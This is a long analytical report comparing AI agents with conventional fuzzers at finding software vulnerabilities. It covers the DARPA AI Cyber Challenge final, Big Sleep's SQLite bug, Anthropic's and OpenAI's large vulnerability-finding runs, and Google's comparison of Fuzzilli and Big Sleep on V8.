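OpenNET reports that Claude used this method to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. The bugs include CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and some logic errors. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. If the harness can reach a crash in some version of a library, the no-crash statement is false for that version. For libraries with such bugs, the proof can therefore hold only for the repaired code, and users of older releases have no guarantee until they update.

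These bugs are better evidence of a new ability than the 30 from Google's model-written harnesses, because the harnesses already existed and OSS-Fuzz had been running fuzzers on projects like these for years. Most of the bugs that a crash would reveal must have needed inputs that the fuzzers did not generate. Some may need inputs of many megabytes, which the proofs cover but fuzzers seldom try because long inputs are slow to run. Others may be in recently added code, where more fuzzing would soon have found them, so the total may overstate what the agent added.

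Formalizing a program can expose bugs even when nobody finishes a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal languages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They attribute such results to formalization forcing the writer, human or model, to spell out every assumption, but say that a run like this does not show that the code is correct.

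### What the proofs leave out

The proved statements came from fuzzing harnesses, so each proof covers only the code that its harness can reach, called the way the harness calls it. The zlib harness that Lyu and colleagues describe never sets the optional file header. A proof for a harness like that would hold for all inputs but would not show whether the header code can crash.

The proofs also concern particular binaries for the RISC-V processor design. Compiling the same source code for x86, the design used in most servers and PCs, produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover. The x86 design is notably harder to model mathematically than RISC-V, according to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced on 30 October 2026 what they believe is the first published proof to cover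 a complete run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program, again with help from frontier models.

Proofs about compiled code have an advantage over proofs about source code because nobody has to trust the compiler. A case from April 2026 shows that bugs can remain in code a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, another proof language. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million runs, which found no memory errors in the application code and two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

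The most important gap in the OSS-Fuzz proofs is that they don't rule out a program exiting normally with the wrong answer. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right answer. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format, but few programs have a standard that precise. Tolmach and Klaus argue that writing the specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using models to find bugs for which no ready-made check exists.

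## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested seven rival systems on the same software, with the same budgets and deadlines, whereas each experiment described so far compared a few systems chosen by one research team. DARPA ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final. The final's scored round began on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Every finalist used both fuzzers and language models. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the bugs planted for it, which gives a rough estimate of what the rest of each system added.

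### How the final worked

The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours and received 53 projects in seven phases. The organizers built the projects from software that OSS-Fuzz tests. Five projects had no harnesses and did not count toward the score. The other 48 came from 24 open-source repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The repositories ranged in size from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

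In 16 of the scored projects, a bug could be anywhere in the code that the harnesses reached, and the systems had 12 hours to find it. In the other 32, the organizers also supplied a code change. Only bugs introduced by that change counted, and the time limit was six hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta planned to give each full scan about 1,500 processor cores and each scan of a code change about 3,000.

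The organizers wrote most of the planted bugs by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Real, unplanted bugs also counted. For both kinds, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash, trip a sanitizer, throw an exception or run out of time. The contest therefore did not test whether a system could recognize a fault that no oracle detects.

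A working input earned one to two points and a correct patch three to six, depending on how quickly the system submitted it. Teams could earn up to one more point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct. They could also gain up to seven points by linking an input, a patch and a warning that concerned the same bug, or lose up to seven if the link was wrong. The organizers then multiplied the score for each project by an accuracy factor, which Team Atlanta gives as 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team with 90% correct submissions lost almost none of its score, while one with 40% lost 13%.

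These rules made patching bugs worth far more than finding them. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, only 79.6 of them for triggering bugs. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding bugs.

### Why 54 of 70 became 54 of 63

The seven systems in the final together found 54 of 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the announcement, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave the total as 70, which put the shares at 77% and 61%. According to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the contest's administrator later determined that the final had contained 63. The note does not explain the other seven. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organizers' database, also count 63, with 40 in C and 23 in Java.

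The systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43, which is 68% of those planted and about 80% of those found. DARPA's article incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the bugs found.

No single system came close to 54. Out of 70 bugs, the *ATLANTIS* report credits Team Atlanta with 43, 42-b3yond-6ug with 41, the security company Theori with 34, and the fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, with 28. FuzzingBrain's own account, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), gives the same total and says that six of the 28 were previously unknown vulnerabilities. These counts appear to include real bugs as well as planted ones, so dividing any team's count by 63 would overstate the share of planted bugs it found.

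DARPA also compares the final, where teams found 86% of the planted bugs, with the August 2024 semifinal, where they found 37%. The semifinal used five repositories, different bugs and a more restrictive computing environment, so the increase does not measure how much the systems improved.

In Carney's slides, the published cost per task of about $152 is the cost per successful submission of any kind, whether an input, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a set of linked findings. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted bugs, although the money also paid for patches and for rival systems finding the same bugs.

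### What an ordinary fuzzer found

To determine which bugs a competent system should have found, Zhang and colleagues ran the plain parallel fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system, with the OSS-Fuzz settings from the final, on every harness that led to a planted bug. Each harness got 16 cores for up to six hours, and a bug counted as found if any of three runs triggered it. The three runs used 8,906 CPU-hours in total, which would cost less than $500 at the cloud rates in the Gondar experiment.

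The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs. Together, the contestants found 22 that it missed. Some entries in the table below were calculated by subtraction, using the totals and unsolved cases that Zhang and colleagues list.

| Bugs | Planted | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by contestants | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| In Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Anywhere in the code | 33 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
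| In a supplied code change | 30 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The contestants found 54 bugs, so 32 of those must be among the fuzzer's 34. The fuzzer therefore found two that none of the seven systems did.

The fuzzer succeeded in C partly because of the bugs the organizers chose. Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux service manager systemd contained 21 of the 40 C bugs. The organizers' notes show that they meant these projects to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes, and a plain fuzzer could trigger most of the bugs there.

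Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the fuzzer's failure in Java. The inputs have to satisfy more rules, as in XML documents. Many of the bugs make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. OSS-Fuzz also supplies poorer sample files for Java projects. Better samples would probably have helped.

The result also supplies a baseline missing from the test of *FuzzingBrain V2*, which used the same 40 C bugs. The plain fuzzer triggered 30 of them, compared with 26 for Claude Code and 36 for FuzzingBrain V2 in that test. The six-bug gap between the fuzzer and FuzzingBrain V2 is only approximate, because the budgets differed and the fuzzer had three runs. It is still a better guide to what FuzzingBrain V2's agents add than their lead over Claude Code.

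### What the contestants added

Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 bugs that the fuzzer had missed. The seventh, Lacrosse, found only one bug in total.

The most common advantage was knowing where to look, because 15 of the 22 added bugs were in code changes that the organizers had supplied. The changes that contained planted bugs were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which a model can read in full. An ordinary fuzzer doesn't use this information and searches the whole program. The comparison is in a sense unfair to the fuzzer, but maintainers have the same information whenever somebody submits a change. Nobody can supply such a hint for a bug that has been in a program for years, and without one the contestants added only seven bugs to the fuzzer's 21.

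Directed fuzzers can also target a known location. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both used them, but every bug the two teams found in a code change was also found by at least one team without a directed fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the systems' success on these bugs to the models' ability to reason about the change. The systems reached some of these bugs even though they lay behind indirect calls, the most common obstacle for Gondar's exploration agent.

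Other bugs needed an input in a complicated format, such as network messages whose fields each state their own length, PDF files with embedded forms, or spreadsheets. The systems could work out the format from the program's source and then generate valid inputs. A person could also write a generator for each format, so for these bugs the models replaced specialist labor. However, nobody could have prepared a generator for a format that the organizers had just invented.

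A third group of bugs lay behind conditions that give a fuzzer little useful feedback. The program might check its input against a text pattern, URL-decode it, normalize its Unicode, or decompress it. A fuzzer that changes one byte of compressed data usually produces data that won't decompress. A model can work backward from the required value to an input that produces it. Zhang and colleagues also list bugs behind arithmetic conditions, and one where a chain of symbolic links in an archive hid a file's final path.

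A solver can in principle handle the arithmetic conditions and some of the simpler encodings, but only Team Atlanta used concolic execution. The team built on SymCC for C and wrote its own engine for Java, after finding that existing tools were not ready for software of this size. The final competition therefore shows little about how many of the 22 bugs a good concolic engine would have found.

### Bugs that nobody triggered

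Neither the fuzzer nor any contestant triggered seven of the planted bugs. Two are in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In one, the input has to pass through AES encryption and a text encoding, and in the other through a series of bitwise operations. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model makes small mistakes at each step of such a calculation, and the mistakes add up. They suggest letting it check its steps with ordinary tools.

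Both are null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. In daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer describes three such errors, all in handlers for network protocols that the organizers had invented. He considered all of curl's planted bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them. He was reading the faulty code, while the contestants also had to produce an input that reached it. A tool that only reports suspicious code might well have flagged both bugs, but it would also have flagged a lot of other code, and he thought that sorting through the other reports was probably a real obstacle for the teams.

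The other five are in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and involve less reasoning. One harness there led to six planted bugs that made the program hang or use too much memory. Different hangs look almost identical in a crash report, so the systems treated several bugs as one. Once a fuzzer had found an easy hang, it also kept triggering that hang and couldn't reach the code behind it. None of the systems tried to patch the easy hang temporarily to get past it, although they all had components for writing patches.

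### How much of the gain came from language models

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 added bugs to language models, mainly because nearly all the teams had built model components while few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. They did not test this with ablations, which would have been too expensive because each system is large and uses models heavily.

The teams' designs offer some indirect evidence. Five teams brought seeds they had collected before the contest from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub, and these seeds may explain part of their gain. Fuzzing Brain and the security company Trail of Bits brought no seeds and added no fuzzers beyond the OSS-Fuzz defaults. Each still found at least seven bugs that the plain fuzzer missed, and language models are by far the most likely reason.

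The evidence is weakest for 42-b3yond-6ug. It used models only for supporting tasks such as writing seeds, alongside collected seeds, extra fuzzers, keyword lists and directed fuzzing. It found at least seven bugs that the plain fuzzer missed, but any of these components could have been responsible.

A team's record of how it found its bugs can overstate what the models added. The FuzzingBrain team reports that its model-based strategies found nearly all of its triggering inputs, while traditional fuzzing found few. Of the team's 28 bugs, 22 were planted, and between 7 and 16 of those were out of the plain fuzzer's reach. The fuzzer could therefore have found at least 6, and perhaps as many as 15, of the bugs the team found mostly with models.

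In the test, the fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a planted bug, whereas the contestants had to search 301 harnesses without knowing which ones mattered. The fuzzer also had no competing tasks and no risk of running out of disk space. A plain fuzzer entered in the contest would probably have found fewer than 34 bugs, so 22 may understate what the contestants added under the same conditions.

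However, six hours is only a quarter of the time earlier studies recommend for testing a fuzzer, and Team Atlanta had far more than 16 cores for most harnesses. Zhang and colleagues accept that a longer run, a different fuzzer or better seeds could each have found more bugs. Extra time would probably not have changed much for the Java bugs, since it did not help Jazzer in the Gondar experiment, whose benchmark includes bugs from this contest. There is no such test for the eight C bugs, and a longer run might have found a few of them.

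The figure of 22 also comes from comparing the combined results of seven systems, each with a budget of up to $135,000, with three runs of one fuzzer, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. The range of 7 to 16 is a better estimate of what one system added.

It is often impossible to tell why a system missed a bug. The teams chose which logs to send to the organizers, and the logs were mainly for live monitoring and scoring. A miss could mean that the system could not find the bug, had crashed, or had used its resources elsewhere.

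Some of the researchers also had a stake in the results. They include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest. Team Atlanta also helped fund the research. The researchers did publish findings unflattering to the contestants, and they had more code, challenge data and logs than an outside group would have had. Still, someone without a system in the contest should repeat the fuzzer test with a larger budget and better seeds.

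### Fuzzing-centered and agent-centered designs

The seven systems relied on language models to very different degrees. The table ranks them by the points they earned for triggering bugs and splits those points between C and Java. The spending figures cover only language models, for both finding and patching bugs.

| Team | Main way of finding bugs | C | Java | Total for finding bugs | Spent on models | Final score |
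|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Three separate systems that mix fuzzers, concolic execution and agents | 52.6 | 27.0 | 79.6 | $29,400 | 392.8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing and program analysis, with seeds from models | 49.1 | 21.1 | 70.1 | $1,100 | 105.0 |
| Theori | Agents that investigate a list of suspected bugs | 22.7 | 31.6 | 54.3 | $11,500 | 210.7 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing with seeds from models, and an agent that writes inputs | 31.0 | 21.3 | 52.4 | $21,100 | 219.4 |
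| Fuzzing Brain | Many model-based strategies, with basic fuzzing | 22.6 | 29.7 | 52.3 | $12,200 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | The widest range of techniques of any team | 31.4 | 16.5 | 47.8 | $2,900 | 135.9 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with help from models | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | $600 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug came second at finding bugs and spent less than 4% as much on models as Team Atlanta. This fits the fuzzer test result, since a good fuzzer could find most of the C bugs and 42-b3yond-6ug earned 49.1 of its 70.1 points in C. Team Atlanta, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish had the three highest scores in C, and all three had added their own fuzzers to the OSS-Fuzz defaults.

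Theori and Fuzzing Brain had the two best scores in Java, where the plain fuzzer found only four bugs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which compares the seven designs based on interviews and was written before the results, describes these two teams as the ones that used language models as their main reasoning engine. This fits the idea that agents help most where fuzzers are weakest.

Some failures had nothing to do with how the systems searched for bugs, and they make the pattern less clear. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every project built from Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, and those projects contained seven of the 23 Java bugs. Theori's lead of 4.6 points in Java might have disappeared without that failure. Theori's low score in C is partly due to a breakdown midway through the contest, when its system stopped scoring before the last Wireshark projects arrived.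 Nearly all the Java bugs had come in the first two phases, so the Java scores are a fairer comparison between designs than the C scores.

Team Atlanta's result suggests that the two approaches are worth combining. The team scored highest in C and third in Java despite the POI failure. *ATLANTIS* describes separate C, Java and multi-language systems, which the team designed to have little in common so that one could continue if another failed. The team writes that traditional program analysis "remains essential", but that most existing tools needed a lot of work to handle real software.

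### Crashes decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the final scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but their systems stopped adding points after the third and fourth phases. The likely cause is a Wireshark project in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses take up about 21 gigabytes each when compiled, roughly a terabyte in total, which could crash a system that did not manage its disk space carefully. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Before that, the system had submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same bug.

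42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patching points because of a fault in the code that submitted patches. It earned 14.2 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0, and finished sixth even though it ranked second at finding bugs. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, mostly wrong patches, and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

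Team Atlanta's system had a rule against patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files were usually harnesses. Hours before the deadline, a test showed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so the rule would have blocked all patches. The team fixed the rule, and later learned that the projects in the final did not use that prefix.

Smaller mistakes made the contestants lose bugs that the plain fuzzer could find. One bug in the video decoder dav1d is an integer overflow that only UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects, and of the seven systems only Trail of Bits' found it. A bug in systemd crashes the program on the second run with the same input, so systems that tried each input once discarded inputs that trigger it. The five bugs in shadowsocks are on different lines of the same function, and several systems counted them as duplicates of one bug.

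Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined the plain fuzzer with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Nobody entered such a system, and the patching agent itself uses a language model. But the estimate implies that a team could have come close to winning by finding bugs with search methods that predate language models, as long as its system kept running.

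### Counting the real bugs

The contestants also found bugs that nobody had planted, though published totals differ. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security work for open-source projects and that handled the reports to maintainers.

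No source matches the three lists bug by bug, but differences in timing and definition probably explain most of the gap. DARPA announced its 18 while the organizers were still reporting bugs to maintainers, and according to Carney's slides, more information would follow. Zhang and colleagues later counted distinct vulnerabilities using the full contest database. Woeste's 27 are candidate issues that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced. They include some that turned out not to matter for security, and two may share a cause that Zhang and colleagues counted once.

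How serious the bugs were and how hard they were to find matter more than the choice of total. Most of the 15 Java bugs on Zhang and colleagues' list make the program exhaust its memory or its call stack. The C bugs include four integer overflows, a memory leak and two buffer overflows. A fuzzer's ordinary oracles detect all these kinds of failure. Four of the Java bugs are in POI. Its developers tell users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they do not treat exceptions as security problems. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of Woeste's 27 issues, but the maintainers had not yet fixed it.

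Nobody ran a plain fuzzer on these projects to see which of the real bugs it would have found. But some projects had fixed bugs before Ada Logics could report them, and Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects new fuzzing harnesses, which led to the same bugs.

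## Bugs found in widely used software

Much of the public case for agents rests on bugs they have found in software that millions of people use. Nobody planted these bugs, and each had survived whatever testing the project received, sometimes for decades. AI companies often add that fuzzers had been running on the software for years. This is strong evidence for agents only if the fuzzers could have reached the bug, which is hard to tell from a single case. A comparison that Google published in October 2026 is more informative, because a fuzzer and an agent searched the same code changes over the same six months.

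### The SQLite bug of 2024

Big Sleep is an agent that Google's security research team, Project Zero, built with Google DeepMind. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside many other programs. The team believed that nobody had publicly reported an earlier case of an AI agent discovering a new and exploitable bug of this kind in software that many people use.

The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and text of a change. It asked the agent to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed, rather than search all of SQLite. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Attackers do it by hand, because similar bugs often remain elsewhere in the code after one is fixed.

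The bug it found involves a field that normally holds a column number but uses −1 for the row's ID. One function, in an extension that generates series of numbers, did not handle −1 and wrote just before the start of a small array. The team had compiled SQLite with its developers' assertions switched on, and one of them stopped the program. The check that caught the bug therefore already existed, but testing had lacked an input that triggered it.

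Project Zero published part of the agent's log, which shows a mixture of reasoning and trial and error. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, first suspected different code that the change had touched. Its first test failed because it needed a module that the build did not include. The agent looked for a built-in replacement, chose the series generator, and wrote a test that crashed in a slightly different place from the one it had been investigating. It described the cause accurately only after the crash. It also relied on prior knowledge of SQLite, and in other runs it often went straight to the series generator without looking up the alternatives.

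SQLite is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, but fuzzers had barely tested this function. The OSS-Fuzz build left the extension out, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the mistake. A third setup, for AFL, tested the same command-line program that the agent used, but few people seem to have run it. The bug was also too recent for earlier years of fuzzing to have found it. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

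Project Zero then fuzzed the command-line program with AFL for 150 CPU-hours and found nothing, even though the team had checked that the seeds contained the two keywords needed to reach the bug. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not help much. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only from a seed very close to the crashing input, because coverage gave the fuzzer little guidance.

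This was a small test. Its 150 CPU-hours would cost about $8 at the cloud rates Fleischer and colleagues used for Gondar, and a run 100 times as long would cost less than $1,000. AFL is also a poor choice for languages like SQL, because most random changes to a query make it invalid and the parser rejects it. Project Zero acknowledged this and thought at the time that a fuzzer written for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

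### Old bugs and newer models

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 model, without a fuzzer, to find a vulnerability in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools, so it could not run the kernel or test an input and relied only on reading code. However, Heelan had already been auditing ksmbd and had found other bugs there, so a human expert had picked a promising place to look.

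In Anthropic's tests in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual machine with the latest versions of open-source projects and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. They reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that they had validated. Some were in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of CPU-hours, and some had gone undetected for decades.

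Carlini and colleagues searched only for memory corruption because a crash or a sanitizer can confirm it, which kept false reports down. A fuzzer would therefore have detected any of the 500 bugs that it triggered. The fuzzers missed these bugs because they lacked an entry point or the right input.

Three examples show how the model got there:

- In Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then read the code, and neither worked. It then read the project's history, found a change that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix.
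- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing and general reading failed again. The model searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, and found several text strings joined together in a buffer that could be too small. Existing fuzzers rarely ran that line because so many conditions had to hold first.
- In CGIF, a library for GIF images, the code assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. The model knew that the format's compression method can break this rule in rare circumstances.

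Of the three bugs, the Ghostscript one is the best evidence that reading code can find what search misses. The model used the project's history, which fuzzers don't, and followed the same method Project Zero had used on SQLite. The OpenSC bug is weaker evidence, since a person could have written a harness that started closer to the faulty line. According to Carlini and colleagues, fuzzers could run every line and take every branch in the CGIF library without triggering its bug.

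Anthropic chose these three examples to illustrate the advantages of language models, so they are probably not typical of the 500. The model's failed attempts at fuzzing are also a weak baseline, because a brief attempt doesn't show that a well-prepared campaign would fail. And because the model always had fuzzers available, it may have found some of the other bugs with them.

Carlini later searched the Linux kernel for bugs. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he told a security conference that he had used Anthropic's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows, one of them 23 years old. He said he had never found a bug of this kind before. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, counted five potential vulnerabilities from this work.

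In April 2026, Anthropic published results for a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Many of the bugs it found were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

### 948 Linux vulnerabilities and two PHP flaws

The largest result came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of an automatic system had validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million in model use. Each vulnerability lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

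OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) describes a system in which one group of agents read the Linux kernel's code and chose the parts most worth searching, which came to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. Other agents then looked for bugs in those parts, and the system tested each suspected bug in a virtual machine. It found 1,724 bugs and showed that 948 of them let a user gain full control and another 291 made the kernel leak information. The cost was about $700 per bug, including the work of proving how serious the bugs were.

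Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If the third refers to the 948, about 630 were new. It would help to know how many of the discussions started with a fuzzer's report rather than with a person or another agent.

Only 21 of the 948 vulnerabilities worked in the hardened setup that Google uses for its kernel security contest, according to OpenNET. That is still a large number for a single run, since the contest saw 26 successful demonstrations in all of 2026. But the total of 948 overstates how many could easily be used against a well-protected system.

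Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, got more public attention in October 2026. They allowed an attacker to take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both had existed for decades and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. Some site owners took their sites down until they had patched the flaws, and Wikipedia did so for certain services.

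Accounts differ on who found the PHP flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security firm Calif identified one of two critical flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently discovered both. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account that Calif found the flaws in August and that OpenAI, Wiz and others verified them later. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and that researchers turned into working attacks in two weeks with AI help.

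These accounts can all be true if the faulty code was decades old and somebody had noticed a symptom two years earlier without understanding how serious it was. In that case, the model contributed partly by working out what a known bug could do. Wiz wrote that showing that the flaws were exploitable took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". This takes skill, but a different skill from finding a bug that no fuzzer had found.

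### What the age of a bug proves

A bug may have existed for much longer than fuzzers have searched for it. The OpenBSD bug is 27 years old, but OSS-Fuzz has existed only since 2016, and in 2023 it covered only about 30% of the average project's code. The SQLite bug and the two-decade-old OpenSSL bug were in code that the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses did not reach.

An agent can exploit this gap by setting up the fuzzing itself. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that prepared harnesses for about a dozen entry points in the compression library zlib, with seeds and several sanitizer builds. The company estimated that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks. The work led to several findings, which were still awaiting disclosure in July 2026. It was part of the same OpenAI initiative that led to the PHP discovery. A list of bugs found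 with AI would not distinguish a zlib bug found by this fuzzing from one that a model found by reading the code.

Old bugs in code that a fuzzer did run are stronger evidence, because the fuzzer had years to trigger them. They are still hard to interpret, because a new harness with different settings might find them as quickly as a model. Google (2024) saw this with cJSON.

Success stories also leave out the cost of failed attempts. Anthropic ran its system on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so that figure alone understates the cost of the search. The other runs led to several dozen more findings.

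The number of false reports matters for the same reason. Commenters on Hacker News argued over the five confirmed bugs from Carlini's work on the Linux kernel, and one compared the result unfavorably with a fuzzer's. Another commenter, mtlynch, replied that Carlini had hundreds of crashes he had not had time to review, so the five were the ones confirmed so far. Nobody can say what share of those crashes are real bugs until somebody reviews them, and the same is true of crashes from a fuzzer.

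A fair test would also include fuzzing on the same budget. At the Gondar experiment's cloud rates, the $20,000 for OpenBSD would pay for about 40 processor cores for a year, and the $1.2 million for the Linux kernel would pay for more than 2,000. Under Böhme and Falk's exponential law, that much fuzzing would find only a few more bugs in code that fuzzing has already saturated, but it could find thousands in code that has never had a good harness.

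Comparisons between bugs found with AI and other bugs can mislead in a similar way. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a Google analysis in which vulnerabilities found with AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Agents may be better at finding such bugs, or people may direct agents at the most exposed software or ask them for the most serious kinds of bug. A comparison of published vulnerabilities does not separate these explanations.

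Even with a suitable harness and a large budget, a fuzzer would be at a disadvantage to an agent on old code, because developers have already fixed most of the bugs that fuzzing found there. The agent would not have this advantage on code that neither tool has been run on before.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on new code

By mid-2026 Google was using AI on a large scale to find bugs in its Chrome browser. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) describes how Chrome's security team uses Gemini models to find, sort and patch vulnerabilities. *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome* (Shah, 2026) gives the best-known figure from that effort. That count does not separate bugs that a model discovered from those that other tools found and a model helped to fix.

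*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) makes a more careful comparison on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google uses two automatic tools there, Fuzzilli and the current version of Big Sleep. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built only for JavaScript engines, and it generates whole JavaScript programs, whereas AFL would change bytes at random. *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes its use against the part of such an engine that compiles JavaScript to machine code while a page is running.

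Both tools search newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with instructions to review new changes and write a test program for each bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes, which files reports in Chrome's public bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April, when the automatic version of Big Sleep started, to the end of September 2026.

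This design avoids several problems of the case reports. Fuzzilli was already running on V8, so the harness question does not arise. Fuzzilli is also a much stronger baseline than AFL was on SQLite, because specialists built it for JavaScript engines. Neither tool had years to find the easy bugs in the changes before the other tool was run on them.

Groß did not compare costs. He writes that Google had put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but had not done the same for Big Sleep, and that neither tool was set up to find bugs as cheaply as possible. So a different split of the same budget might have changed which tool did better.

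### How the ranking changes

Groß's counts show how much depends on what one counts as a bug:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix and were not duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep has about 40% more reports than Fuzzilli in the first row. But in its early months it reported many problems with V8's configuration and with how V8's parts fit together, such as a mechanism that did not yet properly block unsafe settings. These were legitimate bugs with little effect on security. Counting only the reports classed as vulnerabilities removes 346 of Big Sleep's reports and 138 of Fuzzilli's, which leaves Fuzzilli with almost twice as many as Big Sleep.

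That lead is also misleading because it includes duplicates and reports that needed no action. Groß gives the example of a Fuzzilli report from May 2026, which ClusterFuzz filed, assigned to an engineer, and closed the same day because the test program no longer caused a crash. The report was most likely a duplicate that ClusterFuzz missed. ClusterFuzz compares crashes by the list of functions that were running at the time, and the lists for the two reports differed slightly. When an engineer fixed the bug in the other report, this crash stopped too, so ClusterFuzz closed the report without any developer having worked on it.

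Groß therefore counted a vulnerability only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. About one in five of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met these conditions, compared with almost half of Big Sleep's. That difference may matter more than the final totals to maintainers with little time, who have to pick out the distinct bugs that need fixing.

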